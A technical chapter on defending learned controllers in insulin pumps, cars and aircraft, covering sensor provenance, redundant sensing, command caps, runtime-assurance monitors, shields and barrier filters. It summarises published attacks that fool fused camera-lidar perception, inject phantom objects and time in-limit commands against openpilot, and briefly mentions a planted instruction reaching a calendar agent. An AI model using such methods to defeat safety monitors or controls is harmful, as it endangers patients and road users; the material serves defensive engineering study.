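A meter may remain in use after its signature scheme is no longer secure. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected effort to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸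 steps. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and recovering its larger keys is still impractical. But a manufacturer that had built it into a meter would have needed keys twice as long to regain the original security, and a small device may lack the memory or battery power for them. The provenance constraint should therefore require that the manufacturer can replace the scheme in meters already in use, and should identify who decides when to replace it.

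Replacing a scheme creates two risks. First, if each message can specify which scheme to use, an attacker will specify the weakest one, so the service must keep its own list of accepted schemes and remove broken ones. Second, if the meter checks updates with the scheme that has just failed, an attacker can install false software, so the manufacturer must sign updates with a different scheme.

### What a valid signature leaves open

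A valid signature shows that someone with the meter's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the reading is true, the key is still secret, or the sensor is attached to the right patient.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) illustrates the gap with a mobile network in which a learned program moves traffic between cells based on reports from handsets. An attacker with several handsets can create poor conditions in a cell and let the handsets report them accurately. The reports pass every cryptographic check because they aren't forged, but the attacker has still influenced the program.

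Similarly, a camera could correctly record an adversarial patch on a road sign and cryptographically sign the whole image, and the network would still misread the road sign. The calendar agent can receive a planted instruction in an invitation from a colleague's real account, which is why the section on tools treats trust labels separately from signatures. Poisoned training data can also have a valid signature.

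The service can test whether an authentic reading is plausible. A rise from 62 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes would be nearly 24 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose can rise in the body, so the service should reject it. These checks take little computation and catch many sensor faults. However, an attacker who raises the false reading by 2 mg/dL a minute can get from 62 to 180 in 59 minutes without an implausible jump.

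A stricter check compares each reading with the expected effect of earlier doses. If the patient has just received insulin and the readings keep rising, something may be wrong, although a meal could also explain it. An attacker who knows how the patient's body responds can pass this check too, by sending the readings a patient with higher glucose would produce, so the service needs a measurement that the attacker doesn't control.

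### How many sensors are enough

Suppose three sensors measure the same patient's glucose and report 62, 64 and 180 mg/dL. Their average is 102, which is above the usual low-glucose threshold of about 70. The median is 64, which correctly indicates that the patient needs no insulin.

In general, the median of 2*q* + 1 sensors tolerates *q* false ones. The median and the *q* readings ranked below it cannot all be false, and neither can the median and the *q* readings ranked above it. The attacker can therefore move the median only within the range of the true readings. In the example, no value of the third reading can push the median outside 62 to 64.

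Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If two sensors measure the same quantity and report 62 and 180, at least one is wrong, but an engineer can't tell which from the readings alone. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the general form of this result. To detect up to *k* false sensors, the remaining sensors must be enough to determine the system's state after any *k* sensors are removed.

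Most systems have sensors that measure different things, so counting them is not enough. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived a condition for linear systems without noise. The state *x* changes at each step according to *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), and the sensors report *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), where *e*(*t*) is whatever the attacker adds. For any difference *z* between two possible starting states, let *S*(*z*) be the set of sensors whose true readings would differ at some time. The system can recover its state despite any *q* false sensors if and only if

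|*S*(*z*)| > 2*q* for every *z* ≠ 0.

Equivalently, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2*q* sensors are removed. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that calls this property sparse observability.

To see why the number is 2*q*, suppose that only 2*q* sensors distinguish state *x* from state *x* + *z*. The attacker takes control of *q* of them and makes them report what they would under *x* + *z*, while the other *q* correctly report *x*. The remaining sensors give the same readings in both states. Either set of *q* readings could be false, so no program can tell which state is real, however much computing power it has.

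Three sensors may not be enough to tolerate one false sensor. In a hypothetical insulin system, two sensors measure glucose and the third measures only how fast glucose is changing. Suppose one glucose sensor reports a steady 62, the other a steady 180, and the third no change. The third reading is consistent with both levels, so the system cannot tell which glucose sensor is false. Replacing the third sensor with another glucose sensor would solve the problem.

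Al-Eryani connects this condition to a monitor that lets a learned controller act until the system nears a limit and then switches to a verified fallback. With noise-free readings and an immediate response, such a monitor can guarantee safety against *q* false channels if and only if the readings left after removing any 2*q* channels still determine the quantity being limited. This can be easier than determining the whole state. In the invented insulin system, the monitor could enforce a limit on how fast glucose falls, because each of the three sensors can measure the rate of change by itself, but it could not enforce a limit on the glucose level.

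Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for almost all choices of the matrices *A* and *C*, a system can tolerate the largest possible number of false sensors, just under half. Engineers can't safely assume that their own system reaches this limit. Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells had eight measurement channels, so it might have tolerated three false ones, but it tolerated only one. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the number depended on where the counters were. The network tolerated two false channels when they were in adjacent cells and one when they were as far apart as possible.

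Adding a third trusted counter raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six, which included every channel that depended on handsets. The trusted counters could then determine the state on their own. An insulin analyst might therefore do better to protect one good sensor thoroughly than to add several that an attacker can reach.

The guarantee has limits that belong in the record beside the constraint:

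- Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. An attacker who falsifies different sensors in turn may affect more than *q* of them in the period that the calculation covers.
- Real readings contain noise, so a real system can have only a high probability of recovering the right state approximately.
- Checking the condition can mean testing up to 2^*p* combinations of *p* sensors. That is 256 combinations for eight sensors, but over a billion for thirty.
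- Small errors in the model can change the answer. Al-Eryani found that a model error of a fraction of a per cent could change the calculated number of tolerable channels by a factor of three. The analyst should therefore also record how strongly the remaining sensors respond to a change in the state.

### When one attack deceives several sensors

These rules count false sensors without accounting for how hard each one is to falsify. If a single act can deceive two sensors, they should count as one. Experiments on self-driving cars show how easily this happens. These cars often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, partly in the hope that an attacker cannot deceive both.

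Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They changed the shape of objects such as a traffic cone so that neither the camera network nor the lidar network would detect them. An object's shape affects both the image and the pattern of laser returns, so a single altered object could fool both networks. Over 91 per cent of attacks succeeded on recorded driving scenes. In a miniature physical test, a 3D-printed object escaped both sensors 85 to 90 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running the open-source Apollo system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attackers had full knowledge of the software, which made their task easier.

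*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another attack, which leaves the camera untouched and injects false lidar points consistent with its images. This is possible because a single image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. False points anywhere along the line of sight to a real car can match the image, so comparing the sensors reveals no conflict.

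Later attacks need less knowledge of the target. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repeatedly redesign a pedestrian-like object, based only on the detections and confidence scores that two networks returned. One network used the camera alone, and the other combined camera and lidar. The table gives the share of trials in which each network missed the object.

| Object | Camera network missed it | Combined network missed it | Both missed it |
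|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Designed against the camera network | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Designed against the combined network | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Designed against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

An engineer who tested only ordinary pedestrians would multiply 5 per cent by 20 per cent, expect both networks to miss one pedestrian in a hundred, and find that they did. This calculation predicts how often both networks fail by accident, but not how often they miss an object designed to defeat both. Li and colleagues inserted their objects into recorded scenes and simulated the lidar returns, so the rates on a real road could be lower.

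The same table has some evidence for adding a second network. An object designed against the camera network alone hardly affected the combined one, which missed it in 23 per cent of trials instead of 20. A second learned path can therefore make an attack harder, but Li and colleagues overcame it with 800 queries per object.

Comparing a reading with earlier ones doesn't necessarily reveal an attack. Cui and colleagues designed a traffic cone to suppress detection by networks that also use past camera images or the previous nine or ten lidar scans. The cone stands still as the car approaches, so it appears in the past data too.

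An attack can also make different sensors report the same nonexistent object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false camera and lidar data to 400 recorded scenes, and the detector reported the phantom car or pedestrian in 85.5 per cent of them. The phantoms came from real objects in other scenes, so the detector mostly worked correctly on false data. They simulated the effect on the sensors' data without building the equipment. A physical attack would be much harder, because the attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and keep them synchronised to within tens of milliseconds.

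*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveyed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that few tested sensor fusion itself. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences based on fusion, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they described. Adding radar is not a complete defence either. The survey cites an experiment in which one object interfered with lidar, camera and radar at once.

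### Choosing the second path

An independent path should share as little as possible with the first. The analyst can check four things:

- **Learned components:** An attack on one network often works on another. When Li and colleagues replaced the camera network with one they had not attacked, both networks still missed the object in 53.7 per cent of trials. A short program with fixed rules may also make mistakes, but engineers can read it and test its limits.
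- **Physical channel:** Two sensors worn on the skin may both fail under the same electromagnetic interference. A phone or home network that carries both readings is a shared channel too.
- **Supplier:** Different brand names can hide a shared part. Mitra and colleagues list two retinal screening products that rely on the same type of camera, supplied with a computer running Windows 7. They also list four automated insulin systems, from three companies, that use the same two models of glucose sensor.
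- **Software:** Two sensors from different makers may use the same communication library, so that a flaw in it affects both.

For insulin, the finger-prick check on large doses meets most of these requirements if the second meter comes from another maker, and the comparison is simple arithmetic. The phone is still a shared component, so it would be better to compare the readings on the pump or a separate handheld device.

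For a car, the second path could use lidar without a neural network. Cao and colleagues' cone still reflected laser pulses, but the network failed to recognize it. A fixed rule could brake whenever enough lidar points stand above the road surface in the car's path, whatever their shape. This rule would probably stop the car for that cone. It would fail if an attacker removed the laser returns, which other researchers have done, and it would sometimes brake for a harmless plastic bag. A separate radar would be more independent, because the lidar is shared with the learned path.

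### When the paths disagree

The constraint must specify how large a difference between two paths counts as disagreement, and what happens when they disagree. A glucose sensor under the skin lags behind the blood by several minutes, so two readings can differ while glucose is changing, even when neither has been tampered with. A threshold of 30 mg/dL would allow for this, but it would also let an attacker shift one reading by nearly 30 mg/dL without triggering a response. A narrower threshold produces more false alarms. At one reading every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day.

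With three independent sensors, the service can keep using the median and ask the patient to replace the sensor whose reading differs from the other two. Once that sensor is out of use, the service can detect a second false reading by comparing the remaining two sensors but can't correct it, so the next mismatch has to trigger the fallback.

When two sensor paths disagree, it is safer to act on whichever credible reading calls for more caution. If the system always preferred the path that is usually more accurate, an attacker would need to deceive only that one. Given glucose readings of 62 and 180, the service gives no insulin, because insulin would be dangerous if 62 were true. A car should respond to the nearest obstacle that either path reports.

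Al-Eryani compared several versions of this rule in the simulated mobile network, with an attacker who controlled two channels, one more than the network could tolerate. A load of 1 meant a cell was overloaded.

| How the monitor used ambiguous readings | Switched to the fallback | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the explanation that the attacker preferred | Never | 52.9 |
| Switched as soon as the readings were ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.228 |
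| Switched when any possible state was too close to the limit | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| Did the same, but ignored the delay in its own readings | Step 18 | 18.5 |
| Fitted one estimate to all the readings (least squares) | Step 14 | 0.770 |

Switching when any possible state was too close to the limit kept the network safe and let the learned controller run for longer than switching at the first sign of ambiguity. The monitor had to allow for its own delay, because otherwise it switched two steps after the overload began. The least-squares monitor also avoided an overload, but it was not guaranteed to do so against other attacks.

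A cautious switching rule lets the attacker choose when the fallback starts. Al-Eryani proves that, when too many channels can be false, an attacker who can drive the system close enough to its limit can force the switch at will. In the insulin system, an attacker who can't cause an overdose could still make the readings disagree and stop the patient from receiving insulin. High glucose usually takes longer to become dangerous than low glucose, but a patient who goes without insulin for long enough can die.

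The fallback must therefore be safe for as long as the attacker can keep it in use, and must not depend on the sensors in dispute. A backup dosing plan based on finger-prick tests may meet these requirements for several days. Emergency braking meets them less well because, as Cao and colleagues point out, another car may hit a vehicle that stops suddenly. An attacker who can create phantom obstacles could therefore cause a collision by triggering the safety rule. A car might slow down first and brake hard only if the obstacle persists, provided it can still stop in time.

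Frequent false alarms also pressure people to turn the check off. An attacker could cause alarms for a week and send the dangerous reading once the patient has turned it off. The app should let the patient silence the alarm without disabling the comparison. It should resume automatic dosing only after several consecutive readings agree, and it should report repeated disagreements to the clinician, who can order a replacement sensor.

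## Limiting what the controller can command

A learned controller can issue a harmful command even when all its readings are genuine. Its training may have left a flaw, or an adversary may have taken over the surrounding software. To limit the damage, engineers can place an enforcement point just before the actuator, the part that acts on the process, such as an insulin pump or a car's brakes. The rule enforced there should keep even the controller's worst command tolerable until a person or another component can detect it and respond.

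A simple rule needs almost no information, but it blocks many useful commands. Making the rule more precise lets more of those commands through, but the rule then depends on more measurements and on a model of the process, any of which can be wrong.

### Fixed caps and rate limits

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company Comma.ai, uses neural networks to interpret camera images and then controls a car's speed and steering. Its commands reach the car through a separate device called the Panda, whose firmware blocks any command outside a fixed range. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give the limits as 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking.

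The limits give the driver, who must watch the road at all times, a chance to take over. Suppose the software wrongly accelerates at the full 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the average that Chen and colleagues use. By then the car is moving 5 metres per second faster and is about 6 metres further ahead than it would have been. If the car in front was moving at the original speed, the driver can still brake if the gap was 40 metres, but the cars have already collided if it was 5 metres. The cap does not take this gap into account.

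A rate limit restricts how quickly a command may change. If the steering angle can change only slightly in each control cycle, the car drifts instead of swerving suddenly, and the driver has more time to correct it.

Both kinds of limit are easy to verify because the code only compares numbers. As with any enforcement point, the learned controller must not be able to alter the firmware, and no other software may change the command after the firmware checks it.

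### Working out an insulin cap

For an insulin pump, the cap can come from a short calculation. Suppose the last trusted reading, meaning one that passed the provenance and independent-sensing checks, is 120 mg/dL. The danger line is 70 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The most insulin the pump may deliver beyond the patient's need before the next trusted reading is then:

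(120 − 70) / 50 = 1 unit

Insulin is "beyond need" when neither food nor the body's background requirement will use it up. One unneeded unit lowers the patient's glucose to 70 mg/dL and no lower, regardless of how the learned model arrives at its command.

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not medical guidance. The calculation assumes that the reading is exact, the patient is not exercising, background insulin matches the patient's need, and each unit always has the same effect. If the true glucose were 110 and one unit lowered it by 60, the same dose would take the patient to 50. Allowing for both errors would reduce the cap to (110 − 70) / 60, or about 0.67 units.

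Insulin takes hours to act, so five minutes after a one-unit dose, even an accurate reading may still be close to 120. If the pump recalculated the cap from that reading alone, it would permit another unit every five minutes, or 12 units in an hour. The pump therefore has to subtract from the cap any unneeded insulin that is still active. After the first unit, the cap is 1 − 1 = 0, and it stays near zero until that insulin has worn off or glucose has risen.

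The cap also blocks ordinary meal doses. A patient who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate would need 6 units for a 60-gram meal. The food offsets the whole dose if the patient eats it, but the pump cannot detect whether they do. If the meal announcement is false, all 6 units are excess and would lower glucose by up to 300 mg/dL, when it can safely fall by only 50. A permanent cap of 6 units would allow the meal dose, but it would also let an attacker deliver 6 units while the patient slept.

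Conditional authority resolves this conflict by raising the cap only when something outside the learned model shows that a larger dose is appropriate. For example, the pump could require the patient to enter the carbohydrates on the pump and press a physical button. This would permit one dose, up to a maximum set by the clinician, within the next ten minutes. The cap would then return to 1 unit. An attacker who controls the model, the phone and the network could no longer deliver a meal dose without the patient's input at the pump.

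The attacker could still trick the patient into pressing the button, or the patient could confirm a meal and then not eat it. The pump could deliver half the dose at first and the rest after a trusted reading shows glucose rising, but 3 unneeded units would still be dangerous. While the permission lasts, protection therefore depends partly on the patient's confirmation being correct, and the analyst should record that assumption.

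The calculated cap depends on the reading, so if a false reading of 320 passed the checks, the formula would allow 5 units. The pump should therefore also have a fixed cap, perhaps 2 units without confirmation, that applies whatever the reading.

### Limits that depend on the state

The insulin cap is a simple state-dependent limit. For vehicles, the limit has to account for speed as well as position. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point *e* on the track. In each control cycle, a learned controller chooses whether to accelerate or brake. It may accelerate only if:

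*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*

Here *x* is the train's position, *v* its speed, *A* its acceleration, *B* its braking rate, and *T* the longest time until the next decision. The second and third terms give the distance the train covers while accelerating for time *T*, and the last term gives the distance it then needs to stop.

For a train at 20 metres per second, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *T* = 1, the terms after *x* add up to about 230 metres. The controller may accelerate with 240 metres left but must brake with 220 left. An engineer can prove this rule is safe by showing that if a train can stop in time before any permitted choice, it can still do so afterwards.

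The proof requires a braking rate that the train can always achieve. If engineers can guarantee only 0.6 metres per second squared, a train at 20 metres per second needs 333 metres to stop, so the rule makes it slow down early. Feng and colleagues loosen the limit as the train measures its actual acceleration. If the measurements support a guaranteed rate of 0.85, the stopping distance falls to 235 metres.

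The statistical guarantee assumes that measurement errors are random and of a known size. Forged measurements may not fit that assumption, so an adversary could make the brakes appear better than they are. Measurements that can loosen a limit therefore need at least as much protection as those that trigger it.

### Switching to a verified backup

Sometimes reducing a command is not enough, because safety requires a whole manoeuvre, such as turning away from another aircraft. In the Simplex architecture, engineers add a simpler, verified backup controller and a decision module that switches to it while it can still return the system to safety. Engineers do not have to verify the learned controller, because the safety argument relies only on the backup and the decision module. Simplex is a basic form of runtime assurance, in which a separately verified monitor overrides an unverified controller's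 command when it would take the system outside a safe set of states.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, and hover a simulated quadrotor. Before each command takes effect, a monitor predicts the tilt at the next decision, and the backup takes over if the predicted tilt passes a threshold.

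The backup controller commands a force proportional to the tilt, so beyond a certain angle it commands more force than the motor can supply. If the motor can supply at most 10 newtons and the backup commands 1 newton per degree, that angle is 10 degrees. Haroon and colleagues set the switching threshold below that angle so that the motor can always supply the force the backup commands. For the pendulum, the margin was 1.9 degrees.

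Using simplified linear equations, they showed that the backup never moves these systems further from balance, as measured by a combination of tilt and speed. The same check failed for a more realistic quadrotor with 12 state variables. The learned controller flew that quadrotor without the monitor ever intervening, which is encouraging evidence about the learned controller, but it means the flights did not test the backup.

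*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes designs that may switch back and forth frequently from latched designs, which keep the backup in control until specified criteria are met. Latching seems preferable under attack, because a compromised controller would otherwise regain control as soon as the danger passed. An adversary may also force the switch, which "Checking the full set of constraints" covers.

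### Shields

A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked, but not if it is travelling fast. Writing a separate stopping rule for every such case is laborious, so engineers can have a program work out which actions are safe. The result is a shield. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the calculation as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses the worst response that the model allows:

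1. The program marks every state that breaks the safety rule.
2. In each remaining state, it removes any action that could lead to a marked state.
3. It marks any state that has no actions left, and repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes.

The shield blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee, and it permits the rest. The calculation suits a security analysis because it does not depend on how likely each response is. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, provided they stay within the range in the model.

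The computation a shield requires grows quickly with the number of states. Cano and colleagues show that a shield must remember two past positions to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. On a road divided into 100 positions, there are 10,000 possible histories for acceleration and a million for jerk. An insulin system has several continuous variables, so engineers would have to divide each into coarse steps or use another method.

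*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for diabetes control that does not need to list every state. For each candidate dose, a model predicts the patient's glucose over a fixed period, and the shield rejects the dose if the lowest predicted value falls below a threshold. When the model has too little recent history to predict glucose, the shield applies fixed clinical rules instead, so the patient is still protected after a restart. The shield depends on the model's accuracy and does not consider every way the patient's body could respond.

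### Optimisation filters

A filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Hobbs and colleagues give the following formula, which a computer solves afresh in every control cycle:

*u*_act(*x*) = argmin over *u* of ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *M*

The barrier constraint is:

*BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) = *L*_f *h*ᵢ(*x*) + *L*_g *h*ᵢ(*x*) *u* + α(*h*ᵢ(*x*))

The terms are:

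- *x* is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft.
- *u*_des is the command the learned controller wants, and *u*_act is the one the filter sends. "Argmin" selects the *u* that makes the squared difference from *u*_des smallest.
- *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the safety margin for constraint *i*. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the boundary and negative outside. There are *M* such constraints.
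- *L*_f *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the rate at which the margin would change with a command of zero.
- *L*_g *h*ᵢ(*x*) *u* is the change in that rate caused by the command.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, and not at all when it reaches zero.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 metres from a wall, and its speed *u* towards the wall changes as soon as it receives a command. If *d* is the distance to the wall, the margin is *h* = *d* − 5, which shrinks at rate *u*. If the engineer chooses α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the constraint becomes −*u* + 0.5(*d* − 5) ≥ 0, so *u* can be at most 0.5(*d* − 5). At 25 metres, the limit is 10 metres per second, and a command of 6 passes unchanged. At 9 metres, the filter reduces the same command to 2. At 5 metres, the robot must stop moving towards the wall.

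Now suppose the floor is a conveyor belt carrying the robot towards the wall at 1 metre per second. *L*_f *h* is then −1, and every limit falls by 1. At 5 metres, the robot must back away at 1 metre per second to stay where it is. If the engineer left the belt out of the model, the filter would command a stop at 5 metres and the belt would carry the robot too close.

An aircraft can't change speed instantly, so distance alone is a poor margin. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from another but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. The margin has to account for speed, so that in every state the filter treats as safe, the aircraft can carry out some command that keeps it safe. Otherwise, the formula may have no solution when the aircraft is in danger.

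### A neural flight controller under runtime assurance

Hobbs and colleagues were the first to apply STPA to a neural network controller bounded by runtime assurance. They designed their filter for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental control software. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

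The losses included death or injury, damage to the aircraft or to property on the ground, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. Hobbs and colleagues divided the constraints on the wingman's flight among several protections:

| Constraint on the wingman | Protection |
|---|---|
| Keep a minimum distance from the lead aircraft | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
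| Stay inside the permitted airspace | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Stay within limits on quantities such as speed, roll and load | The aircraft's envelope monitor, which gives control to the safety pilot |
| When within 500 feet, keep the nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail | Training, with the safety pilot watching |
| When within 500 feet, stay below the lead so that the safety pilot can see it | Training, with the safety pilot watching |
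| Between 100 and 300 feet away, approach smoothly, at less than 10 feet per second | Training, with the safety pilot watching |
| Stay 50 feet from the lead's path over the last 60 seconds, to avoid its jet wash | Training, with the safety pilot watching |

They call the last four constraints "soft" because a brief violation may do no harm, but the risk grows the longer it lasts. During training, engineers would reward the network for meeting these constraints, but nothing would automatically enforce them in flight.

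The team derived requirements for the filter from the unsafe control actions. The filter must correct any command that would violate the minimum distance or take the aircraft out of its airspace. It must intervene only when necessary, and its manoeuvres must stay within what the airframe and the pilot's body can tolerate. If it fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the pilot, who must also be told that the filter does not enforce the soft constraints.

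The analysis also showed that the filter might have no safe command to choose if the crew switched the network on at the start of a test when the wingman was already too close to the lead or the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required a check on the starting position before the settings reached the filter.

They assumed an environment with no adversary, so an STPA-Sec analyst would also have to consider attacks. In their control structure, the network and the filter receive the same report of the lead aircraft's position. An adversary who falsified it could lead the network towards a collision while the filter calculated a safe margin. The safety pilot could check the lead's position independently by looking out of the window, but only if the wingman stays below the lead. That constraint is one of those left to training, and it should be enforced separately where attacks are possible.

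*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a related monitor, Guardrails, on the X-62. The monitor blended the pilot's roll and load commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including ones where the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Such a pilot is a good stand-in for a malicious controller, though the pilot in these tests did not falsify the aircraft's measurements.

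A human gave the commands in those flights. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulation of the X-62 based on flight data, and the monitor had to turn the aircraft away from another one. The two results support the approach, but neither test used a neural network with a barrier filter on a real aircraft.

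Filters can also handle more constraints than Have Leash needed. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, enforced 14 constraints at once on simulated satellites, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. They used barrier constraints where they could and switched to a backup for others, such as fuel use. They also found that networks trained with a monitor come to depend on it in risky states unless training penalises each intervention. An engineer who trains with the monitor on should therefore also test the network with it off, to see how often safety depends on the monitor alone.

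### Monitors derived from unsafe control actions

Unsafe control actions pair a command with a context, so an engineer can turn them into rules for a program to check. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems that read a glucose sensor and drive an insulin pump automatically. The controllers were conventional software, but the monitor uses only the readings and commands, so it could also supervise a neural network.

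They described the context with four quantities: glucose, the insulin still active in the body, and the rate of change of each. They combined these with four commands, which were to increase, decrease, stop or keep the current insulin rate. This produced 12 rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. One of them is:

*G*[*t*₀, *t*ₑ]((*BG* < *BGT* ∧ *BG*′ < 0) ∧ (*IOB*′ > 0 ∧ *IOB* > β) ⇒ ¬increase)

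*G*[*t*₀, *t*ₑ] means the rule must hold at every moment from *t*₀ to *t*ₑ. *BG* is blood glucose, *BGT* is its target, *IOB* is the active insulin, and a prime marks a rate of change. Under the rule, if glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is above β and rising, the controller must not increase the insulin.

The analysis gives the form of the rule but not the value of β, which differs between patients. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into simulated systems and set each threshold as tightly as they could while still covering every run that became hazardous. For three patients, thresholds learned from other people missed 21 to 28 per cent of the hazardous samples, while personal thresholds missed at most 2 per cent.

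The monitor was tested in 8,820 faulty runs on each of two patient simulators. On one simulator, 33.9 per cent of runs became hazardous without a monitor. The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. When it also corrected commands, it prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused 8 new ones. A monitor that used a learned decision tree warned earlier, but so many of its warnings were false that it prevented only 40 per cent of the hazards and caused 227 new ones.

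Good detection therefore did not guarantee prevention. The correction was crude, because the monitor either stopped the insulin or delivered a fixed maximum. The simulations also left out meals and exercise, which would have made both detection and correction harder.

A successor, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), improved the correction by using a neural network to predict the patient's glucose and planning a series of doses to bring it back into range. In simulation, the system prevented 92.8 per cent of hazards, compared with 50.9 per cent for rules alone, and caused no new ones. But the protection now includes a learned component, so the result supports only a statistical constraint, and a fixed cap in the pump would still be worth having as a backup. *KnowSafe* also places its safety engine inside the pump, as close as possible to the actuator, so that an attacker has fewer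 chances to change the command afterwards.

Both systems assume that the monitor receives genuine sensor data. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) place monitors in several parts of a system to address other causes of hazards. For a car's automatic emergency brake, a data monitor checks sensor readings, a network monitor checks messages for errors and delays, and a functional monitor checks that the controller's output fits its input. One unsafe control action they identify is the brake controller failing to inform the speed controller that it is braking. A monitor that checked only the braking command would miss this, even if the speed controller kept accelerating.

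### Harmful commands within the limits

Experiments on openpilot show how much damage an attacker can do without exceeding a fixed cap. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) simulates malicious software that reads the car's internal messages and alters the acceleration, braking and steering commands. The software also recalculates the checksum of each altered message so that the message appears undamaged.

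The researchers chose when to attack using the same kind of analysis a defender would use. Their table of unsafe contexts lists accelerating as dangerous, for example, when the car ahead is less than two or three seconds away and moving more slowly. The attack software waited for one of these contexts, then issued the matching command, always within openpilot's limits.

Of 1,440 simulated attacks, 1,201 caused a hazard and 641 ended in an accident. The system gave no alert in 1,197 of the hazardous runs. Attacks with random timing and duration caused hazards in only 40 per cent of runs, even though they used stronger commands, such as braking at 4 metres per second squared instead of 3.5. Attacks that began in a dangerous context but lasted for a random 0.5 to 2.5 seconds caused hazards in only 27 per cent of runs. The most successful attacks used the context to choose both their start time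 and their duration.

Steering was the most dangerous command. All 240 attacks that steered right ended in an accident, and the hazard arose after 1.4 seconds on average. openpilot's design allows one second before the car leaves its path significantly, but an average driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, so the limit did not give the driver enough time to respond as intended.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because Zhou and colleagues did not simulate emergency braking and their simulated driver reacted only to an alert, a command beyond the limits or excessive speed. A real driver might also notice a guardrail approaching. The simulation also did not run the Panda's checks, but that matters less because the attack was designed to pass them.

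Chen and colleagues later added emergency braking and a copy of the Panda's limits. They simulated the effects of printed patches that make the network misjudge either the distance to the car ahead or the curve of the road. They planned 120 runs for each type of attack, and the table gives the share of accidents each protection prevented.

| Protection | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
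| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking, using the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, using an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Adding command limits to the driver made little difference against either attack alone. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but the same braking rule was nearly useless when it relied on the attacked data. No combination prevented much more than half the accidents caused by a false curve, because braking does not steer the car back into its lane.

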